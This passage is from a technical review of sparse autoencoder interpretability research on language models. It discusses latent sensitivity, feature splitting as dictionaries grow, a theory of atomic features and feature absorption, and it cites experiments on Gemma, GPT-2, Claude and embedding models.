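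A latent may have low recall because it misses part of its concept. For example, a latent for dogs might not fire on passages about particular breeds if latents for those breeds fire instead. Low recall can also result from a label that is too broad. A latent for pet dogs might fire on every passage about pet dogs and still seem unreliable if it were labelled "dogs". Templeton and colleagues warn that many latents may represent something narrower than their examples suggest.

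### Feature sensitivity

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, avoid the second cause by not using the label. They collected 15 short passages on which a latent fired and asked the language model GPT-4.1-mini to write 10 new texts like them. The latent's sensitivity is the share of these new texts on which it fires.

To check the generated texts, human judges looked at a latent's original examples together with one further text, without being told where it came from. They called 79 per cent of the generated texts that had failed to activate the latent "indistinguishable" from the examples, compared with 83 per cent of real examples. The failures therefore seem to come mostly from the latents and not from the generated texts, although the sample was small (62 generated texts and 24 real ones).

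The main test used a Gemma Scope SAE with 1 million latents for a layer of Gemma 2 2B. Most latents had high sensitivity. Of 1,347 latents that scored at least 0.9 on automated interpretation, 82 (about 6 per cent) fired on half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 fired on a fifth or fewer. Most well-labelled latents are thus reliable by this measure, but their interpretation scores don't identify the exceptions.

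Larger dictionaries had lower sensitivity. The average was between 0.92 and 0.94 for Gemma Scope SAEs with 65,000 latents and between 0.85 and 0.87 for those with 1 million, so the share of misses roughly doubled. At a given dictionary size, SAEs with fewer active latents also had lower sensitivity. Smaller SAEs of seven designs, trained on two language models, showed the same decline with dictionary size. A larger dictionary therefore improves accuracy but makes each label a less reliable guide to when its latent fires.

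These averages leave out 51 per cent of the latents at the smaller size and 79 per cent at the larger, because Tian and colleagues tested only latents that fired at least 15 times in 2 million tokens and still fired on shortened passages. Latents that are rare or depend on a long context could be better or worse.

Sensitivity also doesn't measure recall of a whole concept. If the 57 dog passages in the example were all about pets, the language model would write more texts about pets, and the latent could score 1 even if it never fired on sheepdogs or police dogs. Similarly, a latent that fires on mentions of a landmark only in English could score as well as one that fires on them in every language.

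### Comparing latents with labelled concepts

Another approach starts with texts that people have already sorted by concept. In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2025) used five such datasets to compare Gemma 2 2B with its SAEs. For each concept, they found the 80 neurons or latents with the highest average activation, then measured how many of these the concepts shared. The four parts of speech shared about 38 per cent of their top neurons, but only 18 per cent of their top latents in an SAE with 16,000 latents. The overlap was smaller still in an SAE with 65,000 latents.

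They also calculated a separability score, which compares how strongly a unit fires on each concept. It is 0 if the unit's activations have the same distribution for every concept and 1 if the distributions don't overlap. On DBpedia, a set of texts in 14 classes, the average score was 0.405 for neurons, 0.621 for the SAE with 16,000 latents and 0.680 for the one with 65,000.

SAEs therefore separate these concepts better than neurons do, but the score is weak evidence of whether a latent covers a concept. Fereidouni and colleagues give a unit a score of 1 whenever it fires on only one class, so a latent for a single company would score 1 for the class of companies. A unit that fires weakly on sports news and strongly on business news can also score well, although it responds to two subjects. The score also requires labelled texts, a limitation that *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders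 via Latent Activation Coherence* (2026) points out, and most of the available labels are broad.

In the same paper, Fereidouni and colleagues also tested whether switching off a concept's units removes the concept. When they set all strongly active units for a concept to zero, the SAE gave a more precise result than the neurons in only 19 of 40 comparisons. When they weakened each unit only at activation levels typical of the concept, the SAE did better in 38 of 40. Switching off whole latents should have worked well if each held exactly one concept, so the results suggest that many latents carry other information too.

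### Latents that carry most of the activation

An average over latents gives the same weight to one that fires on most texts and one that fires once in a million tokens. Zhang and Wang argue that evaluations should give more weight to latents that fire often. They start from five criteria for a useful set of latents: each latent stands for one concept, each concept has one latent, the set covers all the concepts of interest, no latent is unused, and only a few latents are active on any input.

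A latent's dominance is its share of the total activation on an input, averaged over inputs. If three latents are active with values of 6, 3 and 1, their shares are 60, 30 and 10 per cent. Across more than 600 SAEs, the ten latents that fired most often supplied a median of 7.8 per cent of the activation on an input, and over 30 per cent in some SAEs. Each SAE had between 4,000 and 128,000 latents, so ten were at most 0.25 per cent of its latents.

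To see whether dominant latents have good labels, Zhang and Wang changed the test used in automated interpretation. They gave a language model three passages, one each from the low, middle and high parts of a latent's activation range, and had it rank them by activation using only the label. Only the exact order counts as correct, so guessing succeeds one time in six. Every question includes a strong activation, so a latent can't pass just because it rarely activates.

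The most dominant quarter of latents averaged 61.8 per cent, compared with 64.1 per cent for the rest. This gap is statistically significant but small, and about a third of the SAEs didn't show it. It was largest for BatchTopK and TopK SAEs, at 5 to 6 percentage points. In Gated and JumpReLU SAEs, the dominant latents scored slightly higher, but not significantly. Zhang and Wang suggest this may be because the SAEs they trained with these two designs had a high L0.

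These percentages also don't measure the share of latents that represent a single concept. The label "mentions of dogs" may be correct even if it doesn't show which of two dog passages activates the latent more strongly.

A strongly active latent doesn't necessarily have a large effect, although Zhang and Wang describe dominant latents as those that contribute most to the model's computation. When Templeton and colleagues asked Claude 3 Sonnet for the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, only three of the ten most active latents were among the ten whose removal changed the answer most. They call this example somewhat cherry-picked, but it shows that rankings by activation and by effect can differ widely.

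The evidence on duplicates is stronger. Zhang and Wang counted two latents as redundant if the cosine between their decoder directions was above 0.7. In the median SAE, a latent in the most dominant quarter had 1.64 times as many redundant partners as the average latent. In one SAE for Pythia-160M, a small language model, one latent fires on "the" and another on possessives such as "its" and "whose". The two latents rarely fire on the same token, but their decoder directions have a cosine of 0.74. Adding either direction to the model's activations raised the score of the same next word by a similar amount.

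Zhang and Wang use the term "feature sharding" for cases where several latents add nearly the same vector in different contexts. Having separate latents for "the" and "its" makes sense if concepts are defined by the text that triggers them, since the words differ. But if concepts are defined by their effect on the model, the two latents split one concept, and their labels hide the connection.

### What happens when someone adds an adjective

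Even if single latents are unreliable, a concept might have a stable group of latents. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) tested this in *Beyond a Bag of Features* with sentences such as "This is a shovel" and "This is a yellow shovel". A yellow shovel is still a shovel, so the latents for "shovel" should stay active and those for "yellow" should become active too. They built 200 sequences, each adding up to five compatible adjectives to a noun, and recorded which latents were active on the noun.

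When adjectives were added to a noun, typically 20 to 60 per cent of the latents that the noun activated alone switched off, and the share rose with the number of adjectives. If "shovel" activates 50 latents, for example, 10 to 30 of them stop firing. The pattern was similar in models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters. SAEs can do better in principle, since wide ones trained on artificial data with known features mostly kept the original latents when a second feature appeared.

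One possible reason is that a latent for the combination replaces the general one. But Matryoshka SAEs, which are designed to reduce such replacements, showed similar losses, so Bolik and colleagues doubt that this is the main cause. In the middle layers, about 60 per cent of the lost latents had been active in an earlier layer, usually on the noun itself. At the layer where these latents disappeared, around 80 per cent had values close to zero on the noun before the nonlinearity, so few had been strongly suppressed.

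Some of the losses may be harmless. A latent for "a noun directly after an article" should switch off when an adjective comes between them. The count also treats barely active and strongly active latents equally, although Templeton and colleagues expect very weak activations to mean little. Still, the lists of active latents for "shovel" and "yellow shovel" would differ much more than the meanings do. The experiment covers only added adjectives, so other ways of wording the same idea could give different results.

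Bolik and colleagues also tested whether sets of latents match human categories. They took words such as "hawk" and "penguin" from psychology studies and grouped them by how many active latents they shared. The groups matched human categories no better than groups based on the cosine similarity of the original activations, so splitting activations into nameable parts didn't make these categories clearer. Within a category, the overlap in latents barely correlated with how typical people found each member, such as how much more typical a robin seems than a penguin as a bird.

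### Which concepts get their own latent

The favourable examples were chosen selectively. Templeton and colleagues chose the bridge latent and three others because their interpretations were straightforward, and say that these four don't represent the whole dictionary. Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the cases they present are successes.

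The Golden Gate Bridge also has a distinctive name and appears often in text. Templeton and colleagues found that, for chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, the chance of finding a latent for a concept depended closely on how often the concept appeared in the training data. A concept had an even chance of having its own latent when it appeared slightly less than once in every N tokens, where N is the number of latents that ever fire. In the largest dictionary, which had 34 million latents, N was about 12 million. That dictionary had latents for only about 60 per cent of London's boroughs, although Claude 3 Sonnet can list them all.

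A dictionary can represent a concept that has no latent of its own. Templeton and colleagues give the example of New York City, which a dictionary could represent with one latent for "large non-capital city" and another for "in New York state". Together they identify the city, but a reader who searched the labels for "New York City" wouldn't find it.

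## Do concepts keep splitting as the dictionary grows?

A larger dictionary might have latents for concepts that a smaller one lacks, such as the London boroughs missing from the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary. But an SAE can also use the extra latents to split concepts that the smaller dictionary already covered. If this splitting never ends, no dictionary is final, and the labels learned from one dictionary may not apply to the next.

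### New latents and narrower latents

Bricken and colleagues found the first examples of feature splitting in the one-layer model they studied in 2023. One latent in a small dictionary fired on base64, a way of writing binary data as ordinary characters. A larger dictionary had three latents in its place: one for letters in base64 text, one for digits, and one for base64 that encodes plain ASCII text. Another latent fired on the word "the" in mathematical prose. It split into a latent for "the" in topology and abstract algebra, one for "the" in complex analysis, and several more.

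The base64 split may be useful, since base64-encoded plain text differs from a base64-encoded image. It's less clear why a description of a language model would need several entries for "the" within mathematics.

Larger dictionaries also gain concepts. Templeton and colleagues found that a larger dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet had latents for chemical elements that a smaller one did not represent. A larger dictionary can therefore contain both new concepts and fragments of old ones, and its size alone doesn't show how many of each it has.

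### True features or composites

Researchers explain the narrow latents in two ways. Bricken and colleagues conjecture that they are closer to the network's true features, which would then lie along neighbouring directions. The rival view is that the true features are more general, and that a narrow latent combines several of them because of the pressure to keep L0 low.

The latents produced by a split usually have similar decoder directions, but we would expect this on either view, because neighbouring features have similar directions and so do composites that share a component.

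Leask and colleagues illustrate the second view with a network that represents three colours (red, green and blue) and three shapes (circle, square and triangle). A dictionary can describe every coloured shape with six latents, one for each colour and one for each shape. If it has room for nine latents, it can instead have one for each combination, such as "blue square":

| | Six basic latents | Nine composite latents |
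|---|---|---|
| Latents active on a blue square (L0) | 2 | 1 |
| Reconstruction error | none | none |
| A latent that fires on everything blue | yes | no |

A sparsity penalty favours the composites even though colour and shape are independent. A penalty on the number of bits would not favour them, because naming one of nine combinations takes the same number of bits as naming one of three colours and one of three shapes.

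An SAE can't give every combination of concepts its own latent. For ten properties with ten possible values each, it would need 100 latents to cover the individual values but 10 billion to cover every combination. Since it has room for only some combinations, it gains most from representing those that occur often. It will probably learn composite latents for common combinations and represent the rest with separate latents for the individual concepts.

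### Moving latents between dictionaries

Leask and colleagues copy latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one, a technique they call stitching. They use it to set their cosine thresholds and to separate new concepts from finer versions of old ones. If a copied latent lowers the error, it adds information that the smaller SAE lacked, and they call it a novel latent. If the error rises, the smaller SAE already had this information and the stitched SAE now represents it twice, so they call it a reconstruction latent.

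Testing every combination of latents would take too long, so the researchers used similarity thresholds (0.7 for GPT-2 and 0.4 for Gemma 2) to sort the latents into novel and similar ones. To move from the smaller dictionary to the larger one, they first added the novel latents one by one, which raised L0 and lowered the error. They then replaced each group of similar latents in the smaller dictionary with its counterparts from the larger one. These swaps almost always lowered L0. They also lowered the error on average, although many individual swaps raised it.

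They moved this way through five GPT-2 dictionaries, from 768 to 12,288 latents, and between two Gemma Scope dictionaries with 16,384 and 32,768 latents.

In GPT-2, 657 of the 1,536 latents in a larger dictionary (43 per cent) had no match in a dictionary of 768, and adding all 657 to the smaller dictionary reduced its error by almost 10 per cent. Differences between training runs can't explain this, because 94 per cent of latents had a match when Leask and colleagues compared dictionaries of the same size. The other 879 latents in the larger dictionary each matched one of the 768, so some latents in the smaller dictionary must match more than one in the larger.

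One novel latent, for "make sure", was missing from the smaller dictionary. When this latent was active, the smaller SAE's error rose from 2.70 to 3.29, while the larger SAE's rose only from 2.23 to 2.52. Part of the smaller SAE's error therefore comes from missing concepts.

The 768-latent dictionary leaves some things out altogether, so it is not simply a coarse summary of a larger one, which would cover everything in less detail. Some reconstruction latents were also similar to several latents in the smaller dictionary. If larger dictionaries only divided old latents, each narrow latent would resemble just one of them. A latent that resembles several looks more like a combination of concepts, such as "blue square".

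### Taking latents apart

If a latent is a composite, researchers should be able to break it down. Leask and colleagues tried this by training a second SAE, a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 decoder directions of a GPT-2 SAE instead of on a network's activations. The meta-SAE had 2,304 latents, and about four were active for each direction.

Many of the parts made sense. The latent for Albert Einstein had parts for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. The one for rugby had parts for sports, sports leagues, Ireland and words starting with R. The parts also resembled latents that an ordinary SAE of similar size (3,072 latents) had learned directly from GPT-2's activations. When Leask and colleagues replaced the parts with the most similar latents from that SAE and retrained the encoder, the meta-SAE became only slightly less accurate.

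In a test of whether the parts describe the whole, the language model GPT-4o-mini read descriptions of a latent's parts and tried to pick the latent from five descriptions. It was right for 73 per cent of 1,000 latents, compared with 20 per cent by chance. However, the four wrong options were random latents. A description like "scientist" is enough to tell Einstein from rugby but not from Max Planck, so the test doesn't show that the parts identify Einstein.

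The meta-SAE also explained only 55 per cent of the variance in the decoder directions. The remaining 45 per cent could include a component specific to Einstein. If so, the Einstein latent would be a specific feature stored near related ones, as Bricken and colleagues conjectured, and its general parts would only describe the features around it. The experiment shows that decoder directions share a lot of structure, but it doesn't prove that they consist only of shared parts.

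Leask and colleagues concluded that larger SAEs are unlikely to produce a unique and complete list of atomic features, and advised researchers to try several dictionary sizes for each task. When they used single latents to classify text in eight datasets, the effect of dictionary size on accuracy differed between datasets.

### A theory of atomic features

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, defend the opposite conclusion. They start from a strict version of the linear representation hypothesis, which they call their postulate. It assumes that there are M fixed directions, the columns of a matrix A, and that every activation is exactly a sum of at most K of them:

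f(x) = Az(x)

Here f(x) is the activation for the input x, and z(x) lists the nonnegative strengths of the M features. The postulate allows superposition but requires any combination v of up to 2K features to produce an activation at least γ times as long as v, for some fixed positive γ. Two different combinations of K features therefore never produce the same activation, so the features can be recovered from it.

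Peng and colleagues prove that this description is unique in a strong sense, assuming that any K features can occur together and that their strengths vary freely. No other dictionary can reproduce all the activations with fewer than K active latents. A dictionary with fewer than M latents needs at least 2K active latents on some inputs, and one with exactly M latents, K of them active, must be the original. They therefore call the features atomic.

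They explain the result with an invented vocabulary. Someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day might save space by describing both with the single word "sidewalktree". Describing a tree on its own would then require a second word, "nosidewalk", to cancel part of the first. This vocabulary has as many words as "tree" and "sidewalk", but it takes both of them to describe a tree alone.

The nine composites for coloured shapes can reproduce every input with one active latent instead of two without contradicting the theorem. The theorem doesn't cover this example, partly because a shape never has two colours, but mainly because every blue square has the same amount of "blue" and of "square". Suppose instead that the two strengths vary independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. A single "blue square" latent can scale both up or down together, but it can't represent a lot of blue with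 a little square. On average, it leaves an eighth of the activation's squared length unexplained, while the two basic latents leave nothing. Whether composites lose accuracy therefore depends on how freely the strengths of real features vary.

### How many atoms an SAE should find

The uniqueness theorem concerns dictionaries that reproduce activations exactly, which SAEs don't do. A second theorem, which Peng and colleagues call the recovery principle, covers dictionaries that have fewer than M latents and leave some error. An atom's prevalence is the share of inputs on which it is active. If a dictionary has m latents, the tail T(m) is the sum of the prevalences of all atoms after the m most common ones. The dictionary is guaranteed to contain a close match for atom i if its prevalence pᵢ satisfies

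pᵢ ≥ C × T(m)

where C is a constant that doesn't depend on m or M. As a dictionary grows, the tail shrinks and more atoms pass the test, starting with the most common.

The theorem assumes that the SAE allows the right number of active latents, K, and that its error is within a constant factor of the lowest possible. It also assumes that no atom always occurs together with another and, again, that strengths vary freely. A third theorem allows general "parent" features that are active whenever one of their "children" is. Under this theorem, a large enough dictionary has latents that fire on the parent and on each child. This differs from both earlier views of splitting, since "pet" and "dog" can both be true features.

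Peng and colleagues derive three predictions:

- Many latents in a small dictionary have a match in every larger one.
- Dictionaries trained on different data share many latents, namely those for atoms common in both datasets.
- A large enough dictionary has latents for both parents and children, even if a medium-sized dictionary has lost the parents.

The theorem guarantees far fewer matches than "many" suggests. Suppose an atom's prevalence falls with its rank as rank^−1.5. The combined prevalence of all atoms after the first m is then about 2/√m on the same scale, so atom i is guaranteed a match if i^−1.5 is at least 2C/√m. The number of guaranteed atoms therefore grows only as the cube root of m, so a dictionary must be eight times as large to double it. The formulas in the proof also give a value of C above 10^3,000 when K is 32, so the theorem guarantees no matches unless the dictionary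 has room for practically every atom.

Peng and colleagues call the guarantee fairly weak and suspect the true bound is better. They used AI to prove the final versions of their theorems and published proofs that a computer can check, so the main doubt is whether the assumptions hold for real networks. For example, the postulate does not allow for the nonlinear error that Engels and colleagues found in SAEs for Gemma 2.

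### Matches across dictionary sizes

Peng and colleagues tested the predictions on two embedding models, Google's gemini-embedding-2 and Nvidia's llama-embed-nemotron-8b. An embedding model turns a whole text into a single list of 3,072 or 4,096 numbers, depending on the model, which search engines can compare with those of other texts. For each model, they trained TopK SAEs of nine sizes, from 512 to 131,072 latents, on about 90 million embeddings.

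They compared each dictionary with every larger one and paired latents whose decoder directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, allowing each latent at most one partner per comparison. A latent is persistent if it has a partner in every larger dictionary.

| Dictionary size | Active latents | Larger dictionaries searched | Persistent, Gemini | Persistent, Nemotron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
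| 512 | 32 | 8 | 59.2% | 50.6% |
| 4,096 | 32 | 5 | 72.6% | 69.4% |
| 32,768 | 64 | 2 | 48.5% | 38.9% |

In Gemini, the number of persistent latents grows 52-fold between the first and last rows, from 303 to 15,881. At the exponent of −1.5, the number the theorem guarantees would grow only fourfold. The theorem gives a minimum, so the larger increase doesn't contradict it, but the theorem didn't predict the 70 per cent.

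Common latents were more likely to persist, as the theory predicts. In dictionaries with 16,384 to 65,536 latents, a randomly chosen persistent latent was more common than a randomly chosen non-persistent one 80 to 92 per cent of the time. The link was weaker in the smallest dictionaries.

A feature's persistence as the dictionary grows is, by itself, weak evidence that the feature is atomic. Principal component analysis (PCA), for example, is a standard method that finds the directions along which data vary most. Its first 512 directions are the same whether a researcher keeps 512 or 1,024, yet few people would call them atomic features.

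A cosine threshold of 0.7 also allows a concept to match a composite. If "blue" and "square" are at right angles and contribute equally to "blue square", the composite has a cosine of 0.707 with each. Each of the six basic latents in the example of coloured shapes could then match a different one of the nine composites, with "blue" matching "blue square" and "square" matching "red square", for example. Every basic latent would pass the test for persistence, although the larger dictionary contains none of them.

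Peng and colleagues also compared when latents fire, which guards better against this problem. If all nine combinations are equally common, the activations of "blue" and "blue square" have a correlation of 0.5. When the researchers required a correlation of at least 0.7, 59.7 per cent of Gemini latents and 66.4 per cent of Nemotron latents in the dictionaries of 4,096 were persistent. These figures are only a little lower than those based on decoder directions, and they are stronger evidence.

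Even this test would miss some splits. For rare latents that are either on or off, a latent's correlation with a narrower version of itself is about the square root of the share of its cases that the narrower one covers. If a latent for dogs splits into one for pet dogs, with 60 per cent of the cases, and one for working dogs, with 40 per cent, its correlation with the pet-dog latent is about 0.77. The dog latent would therefore count as persistent, although no latent in the larger dictionary covers all dogs.

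Peng and colleagues used a simulation to estimate how many latents should persist if the theory is true. They generated data from known atoms, with eight active at a time, and trained SAEs that also allowed eight active latents. On average, at least 92 per cent of latents persisted by activation at every size, at a threshold of 0.8. With the embeddings, 60 to 66 per cent persisted at a looser threshold of 0.7. The gap could mean that embeddings don't fully satisfy the postulate. It could also mean that the SAEs allowed the wrong number of active latents or were too small, since nobody knows K or M for a real network.

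### Matches across training data

To test the second prediction, Peng and colleagues trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on five collections of text. These were the full collection, its Wikipedia-based datasets, its other datasets, and the two parts of a random split of the datasets. Between 26 and 59 per cent of latents had a match in a dictionary trained on another collection. For PCA directions, the share was at most 15 per cent and usually zero.

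PCA fails this test, so the test is harder to pass without stable features. But PCA is a weak baseline, because its directions must be at right angles to each other and a small change in the data can rotate any two that explain similar amounts of variance. Only two of the ten pairs of collections had no datasets in common, so some of the agreement reflects shared training text.

Two further results support the prediction. When Peng and colleagues counted only pairs in which neither latent had another possible partner, the range shifted only slightly, to between 25 and 57 per cent. Matched latents were much more common in both collections than unmatched ones, and this held for the pairs without shared datasets.

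In every comparison, at least 41 per cent of latents still have no match. Under the theory, these could be due to atoms that are rare in one of the collections. But the theory doesn't predict how many latents should go unmatched, so almost any number of matches above the PCA level would have counted as a success.

### Parents lost and regained

To test the third prediction, Peng and colleagues used concepts with known parents and children: the first letters of 200,000 common English words, the countries and continents of 69,182 cities, and the biological classification of 123,495 species. For each category, they picked the latent that best identified its members in one half of the data, then scored it on the other half using F1, which combines precision and recall. Average F1 was highest at every level of the hierarchy in dictionaries with 65,536 or 131,072 latents.

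The letter "a" in Gemini provides the clearest example of a lost parent. The table shows the recall of the latent that best detects words starting with "a", for four groups of these words:

| Dictionary size | Active latents | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 32 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 128 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

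The smallest dictionary has a good general latent. In the dictionary of 2,048, separate latents for "ab", "ap" and "as" cover 78 to 89 per cent of their groups, and the general latent misses most of these words. In the largest dictionary, the general latent again covers nearly all of them, and separate latents for the same groups fire alongside it.

Peng and colleagues explain this with composites, which they call molecules. Suppose every input contains the feature "pet" together with either "cat" or "dog". With one latent, the SAE learns "pet" with a little of "cat" and "dog" mixed in. With two, it learns "pet and cat" and "pet and dog", so no latent fires on every pet. With three, it can learn "pet", "cat" and "dog" separately.

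But the third latent doesn't always help. If the strengths are fixed, the two composites reproduce every input exactly with one active latent, while the three atoms need two. Separating the atoms helps the SAE only if the strengths vary or if it can use more active latents.

Larger dictionaries also separated meanings that a small one had combined. One Gemini latent in the dictionary of 4,096 fired on the word "transform", on the Transformers toy and film franchise, and on electrical transformers. The largest dictionary had separate latents for these. This kind of splitting makes a description easier to read, because the original latent didn't stand for one concept.

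The largest Gemini dictionary also contained 114,762 pairs of latents in which a general latent usually fired whenever a more specific one did, but also fired on many other texts. One chain of these pairs runs from "food" to "potatoes" to "hash browns". General and specific latents can therefore fire together in a large dictionary. However, the general latent only had to fire in about 70 per cent of the specific latent's cases, so it could still miss more than a quarter of them.

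Finding some parents also depended on how the researchers phrased the input. No dictionary of any size had a latent that reliably detected a city's continent until they phrased the input as a question about which continent the city is in.

### The number of active latents

The number of active latents in these dictionaries increased with dictionary size, from 32 in those with up to 4,096 latents to 128 in the two largest. The general latent for "a" disappeared in a dictionary with 32 active latents and reappeared in a larger one with 128. Either the larger size or the higher number of active latents could have restored it.

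Peng and colleagues separated the effect of dictionary size from that of the number of active latents. They retrained dictionaries of 512, 4,096 and 32,768 latents with 128 active latents each, and the loss of parents disappeared. They conclude that splitting may result mainly from too few active latents, not from the dictionary's size. This weakens the third prediction, because the parents' return is no longer evidence that large dictionaries recover them. It strengthens the case that many narrow latents are composites, since an SAE that can activate "a" and "ab" together does not have to merge them.

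The first prediction fit the results better with 128 active latents. In dictionaries of 4,096 latents, the share that persisted fell from 72.6 to 58.7 per cent for Gemini and from 69.4 to 63.6 per cent for Nemotron. Many latents therefore persist even when the number of active latents doesn't change with dictionary size.

The price is a longer description of each input, with 128 labels to read instead of 32.

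In Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues found latents for Alcatraz, the Presidio and other places in San Francisco near the latent for the Golden Gate Bridge. Peng and colleagues apply the same explanation here, suggesting that these latents are composites with a shared San Francisco component, and that the SAEs had too few active latents to separate it. In Gemini, the typical cosine between latents for words starting with "a" fell from 0.144 in the dictionary of 32,768 latents, with 64 active, to 0.008 in the largest dictionary, with 128 active.

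The SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet averaged up to 300 active latents per token. If that was too few, K must be larger for Claude than the 128 that seemed sufficient for short prefixes in Gemini. That is possible, since the networks differ, but it also makes the theory hard to refute, because whenever a dictionary contains composites, the theory's defenders can say that the dictionary needed more latents or more active ones.

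### Where the results conflict

Much of the evidence from Leask and colleagues fits the theory of atomic features. The recovery principle implies that small dictionaries miss concepts, and stitching shows that they do. Peng and colleagues also expect composites such as "blue square" when an SAE has too few active latents. In the GPT-2 dictionaries, the average number of active latents per token (L0) stayed between 35 and 44 while the total number of latents grew from 768 to 98,304. If GPT-2 needs more than 44 atoms to describe a token, training would have favored composites in all eight SAEs, and the larger ones had more latents available to represent them.

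The two teams disagree about what happens as dictionaries grow further. Leask and colleagues found that latents were often composites, especially in larger dictionaries, and doubt that a dictionary of any size would give a complete list of atomic features. Peng and colleagues expect composites to break down into stable atoms if enough latents are active.

Decomposing latents can't settle which account is right, because it can work in both directions on the same data. Leask and colleagues broke down latents of a large dictionary into parts that resembled the latents of a small one. Peng and colleagues did the reverse, expressing the latents of smaller dictionaries as mixtures of those in their largest, which they treated as atoms. In the example of coloured shapes, "blue square" is the sum of "blue" and "square", but the average of the three blue composites also approximates "blue", with a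 cosine of 0.87.

They also studied different kinds of networks. An activation in GPT-2 or Gemma 2 belongs to a single token and includes information for predicting the next one, while an embedding covers a whole text. Features that stay the same across dictionary sizes might be easier to find in embeddings. Peng and colleagues suggest testing other kinds of activation next.

A direct test would use the same network and vary dictionary size and L0 separately. Researchers could train GPT-2 dictionaries with 49,152 latents and an L0 well above 44, then decompose the Einstein latent again. If the theory of atomic features is right, the parts for "scientist" and "Germany" should become separate latents that fire alongside a latent for Einstein. If they remain inside the Einstein latent however high L0 goes, a low L0 can't be the reason they were combined.

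## Why do general features leave exceptions, and can training prevent them?

In one Gemini dictionary, latents for "ab", "ap" and "as" activated in place of the general latent for "a" on most words starting with those letters. The narrower latents also supply the general latent's part of the reconstruction. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) named this pattern feature absorption in *A is for Absorption*. They found it in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of published ones.

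Absorption is harder to notice than ordinary splitting. As an example of ordinary splitting, one Gemma Scope SAE has a latent for tokens starting with a lowercase "l" and another for tokens starting with a capital "L". A reader who finds both can treat them as one concept. After absorption, the general latent still looks complete, so the reader has no reason to search for the cases it misses.

### A latent that misses the word "short"

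First letters suit this study because a computer can check them. Chanin and colleagues gave Gemma 2 2B examples such as "tartan has the first letter: T", followed by the same phrase for a new word, and recorded the activations on the new word. For each letter, they trained a linear classifier, called a probe, to recognise words starting with that letter. They then looked for the SAE latent whose encoder direction was most similar to the probe.

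They repeated this for the Gemma Scope SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents. Most letters had one or two latents that clearly stood out, but no SAE classified first letters as well as the probes. The latents had high precision and low recall in SAEs with a low L0, and the reverse in SAEs with a high L0.

One SAE (16,000 latents, L0 of 59) has a latent that seems to mean "starts with S", with an F1 score of 0.81. It doesn't fire on "short", although the probe classifies that word correctly and Gemma can name its first letter. Instead, another latent fires on "short", "SHORT" and other forms of the word. Its decoder direction has a cosine of only 0.12 with the probe, about a fifth of the general latent's. But the "short" latent fires about five times as strongly, so it adds a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction to the activation.

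Chanin and colleagues then tested whether Gemma uses this component. They set latents to zero one at a time and measured how far the model's score for the correct letter fell relative to its average score for the other letters. Removing the "short" latent lowered the relative score by more than 6, while removing any other latent had an effect of less than 0.5. When they repeated the test after taking the probe's direction out of the "short" latent, the latent's effect almost disappeared. So Gemma relies on the "short" latent's small "starts with S" component to name the letter.

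### Counting the exceptions

To measure absorption across many SAEs, Chanin and colleagues used the following procedure for each letter:

1. Find the latents that represent the letter. Start with the best one and add another for as long as each addition raises F1 by more than 0.03. This keeps splits such as "l" and "L" from counting as absorption.
2. Collect the words that the probe classifies correctly but on which none of these latents fires.
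3. For up to 200 of these words, estimate the effect of removing each active latent. Count a case of absorption if the latent with the largest effect has a cosine above 0.025 with the probe and its effect is at least 1 larger than the next.
4. Divide the number of cases by the number of words that the probe classifies correctly.

This rate probably underestimates absorption. It leaves out words on which the general latent still fires weakly, and words for which several specific latents together encode the letter. It also can't measure absorption after layer 17 of Gemma's 26 layers, because by then the model has copied the letter to the position where it writes the answer, so removing latents at the word's position no longer affects the answer.

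The absorption rate was higher in larger dictionaries and in those with a lower L0, and it varied widely between letters. Chanin and colleagues also found absorption in SAEs they trained on two other small models, Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B.

Two later papers report rates from versions of this test for SAEs with 65,536 latents on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) report a rate of 0.49 for a BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 40, which means that about half of the words the probe recognised were exceptions. In *C²R*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) report 0.19 for the same design with an L0 of 100. The two teams used different training text, so L0 may not explain the whole difference.

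### Why training produces exceptions

Chanin and colleagues prove that absorption lowers the training loss whenever one concept (the child) occurs only with another (the parent). For example, the parent could be "starts with S" and the child "short". Let p be the parent's direction and c the child's, both of length 1 and at right angles to each other. An input with only the parent gives the activation p, and an input with the child gives p + c.

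Suppose that the child latent's decoder direction is c + δp, where δ is a number between 0 and 1, and that the parent latent's encoder is p − δc. The parent latent then fires less strongly when the child is present:

| Activation | Parent latent | Child latent | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | 1 | 0 | p |
| p + c | 1 − δ | 1 | (1 − δ)p + (c + δp) = p + c |

The reconstruction is perfect for every value of δ, but the total activation on child inputs falls from 2 to 2 − δ. An L1 penalty therefore pushes δ towards 1, where the parent latent does not activate on those inputs and the child latent represents both the parent and child features.

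If the parent is present in 10 per cent of inputs and the child in 2 per cent, full absorption lowers L0 from 0.12 to 0.10 and the parent latent's recall from 100 to 80 per cent. The reduction in L0 is the same as in the earlier example of "bird" and "animal other than a bird", where a hierarchical code would have let the general latent cover every animal without using more bits.

In the proof, the child latent's decoder direction grows longer as δ rises. Many SAEs fix the length of every decoder direction at 1, so the child latent has to fire more strongly to compensate. The total activation on child inputs is then (1 − δ) + √(1 + δ²), which falls from 2 to 1.41, instead of to 1, as δ rises from 0 to 1. More absorption therefore still lowers the penalty, but by less.

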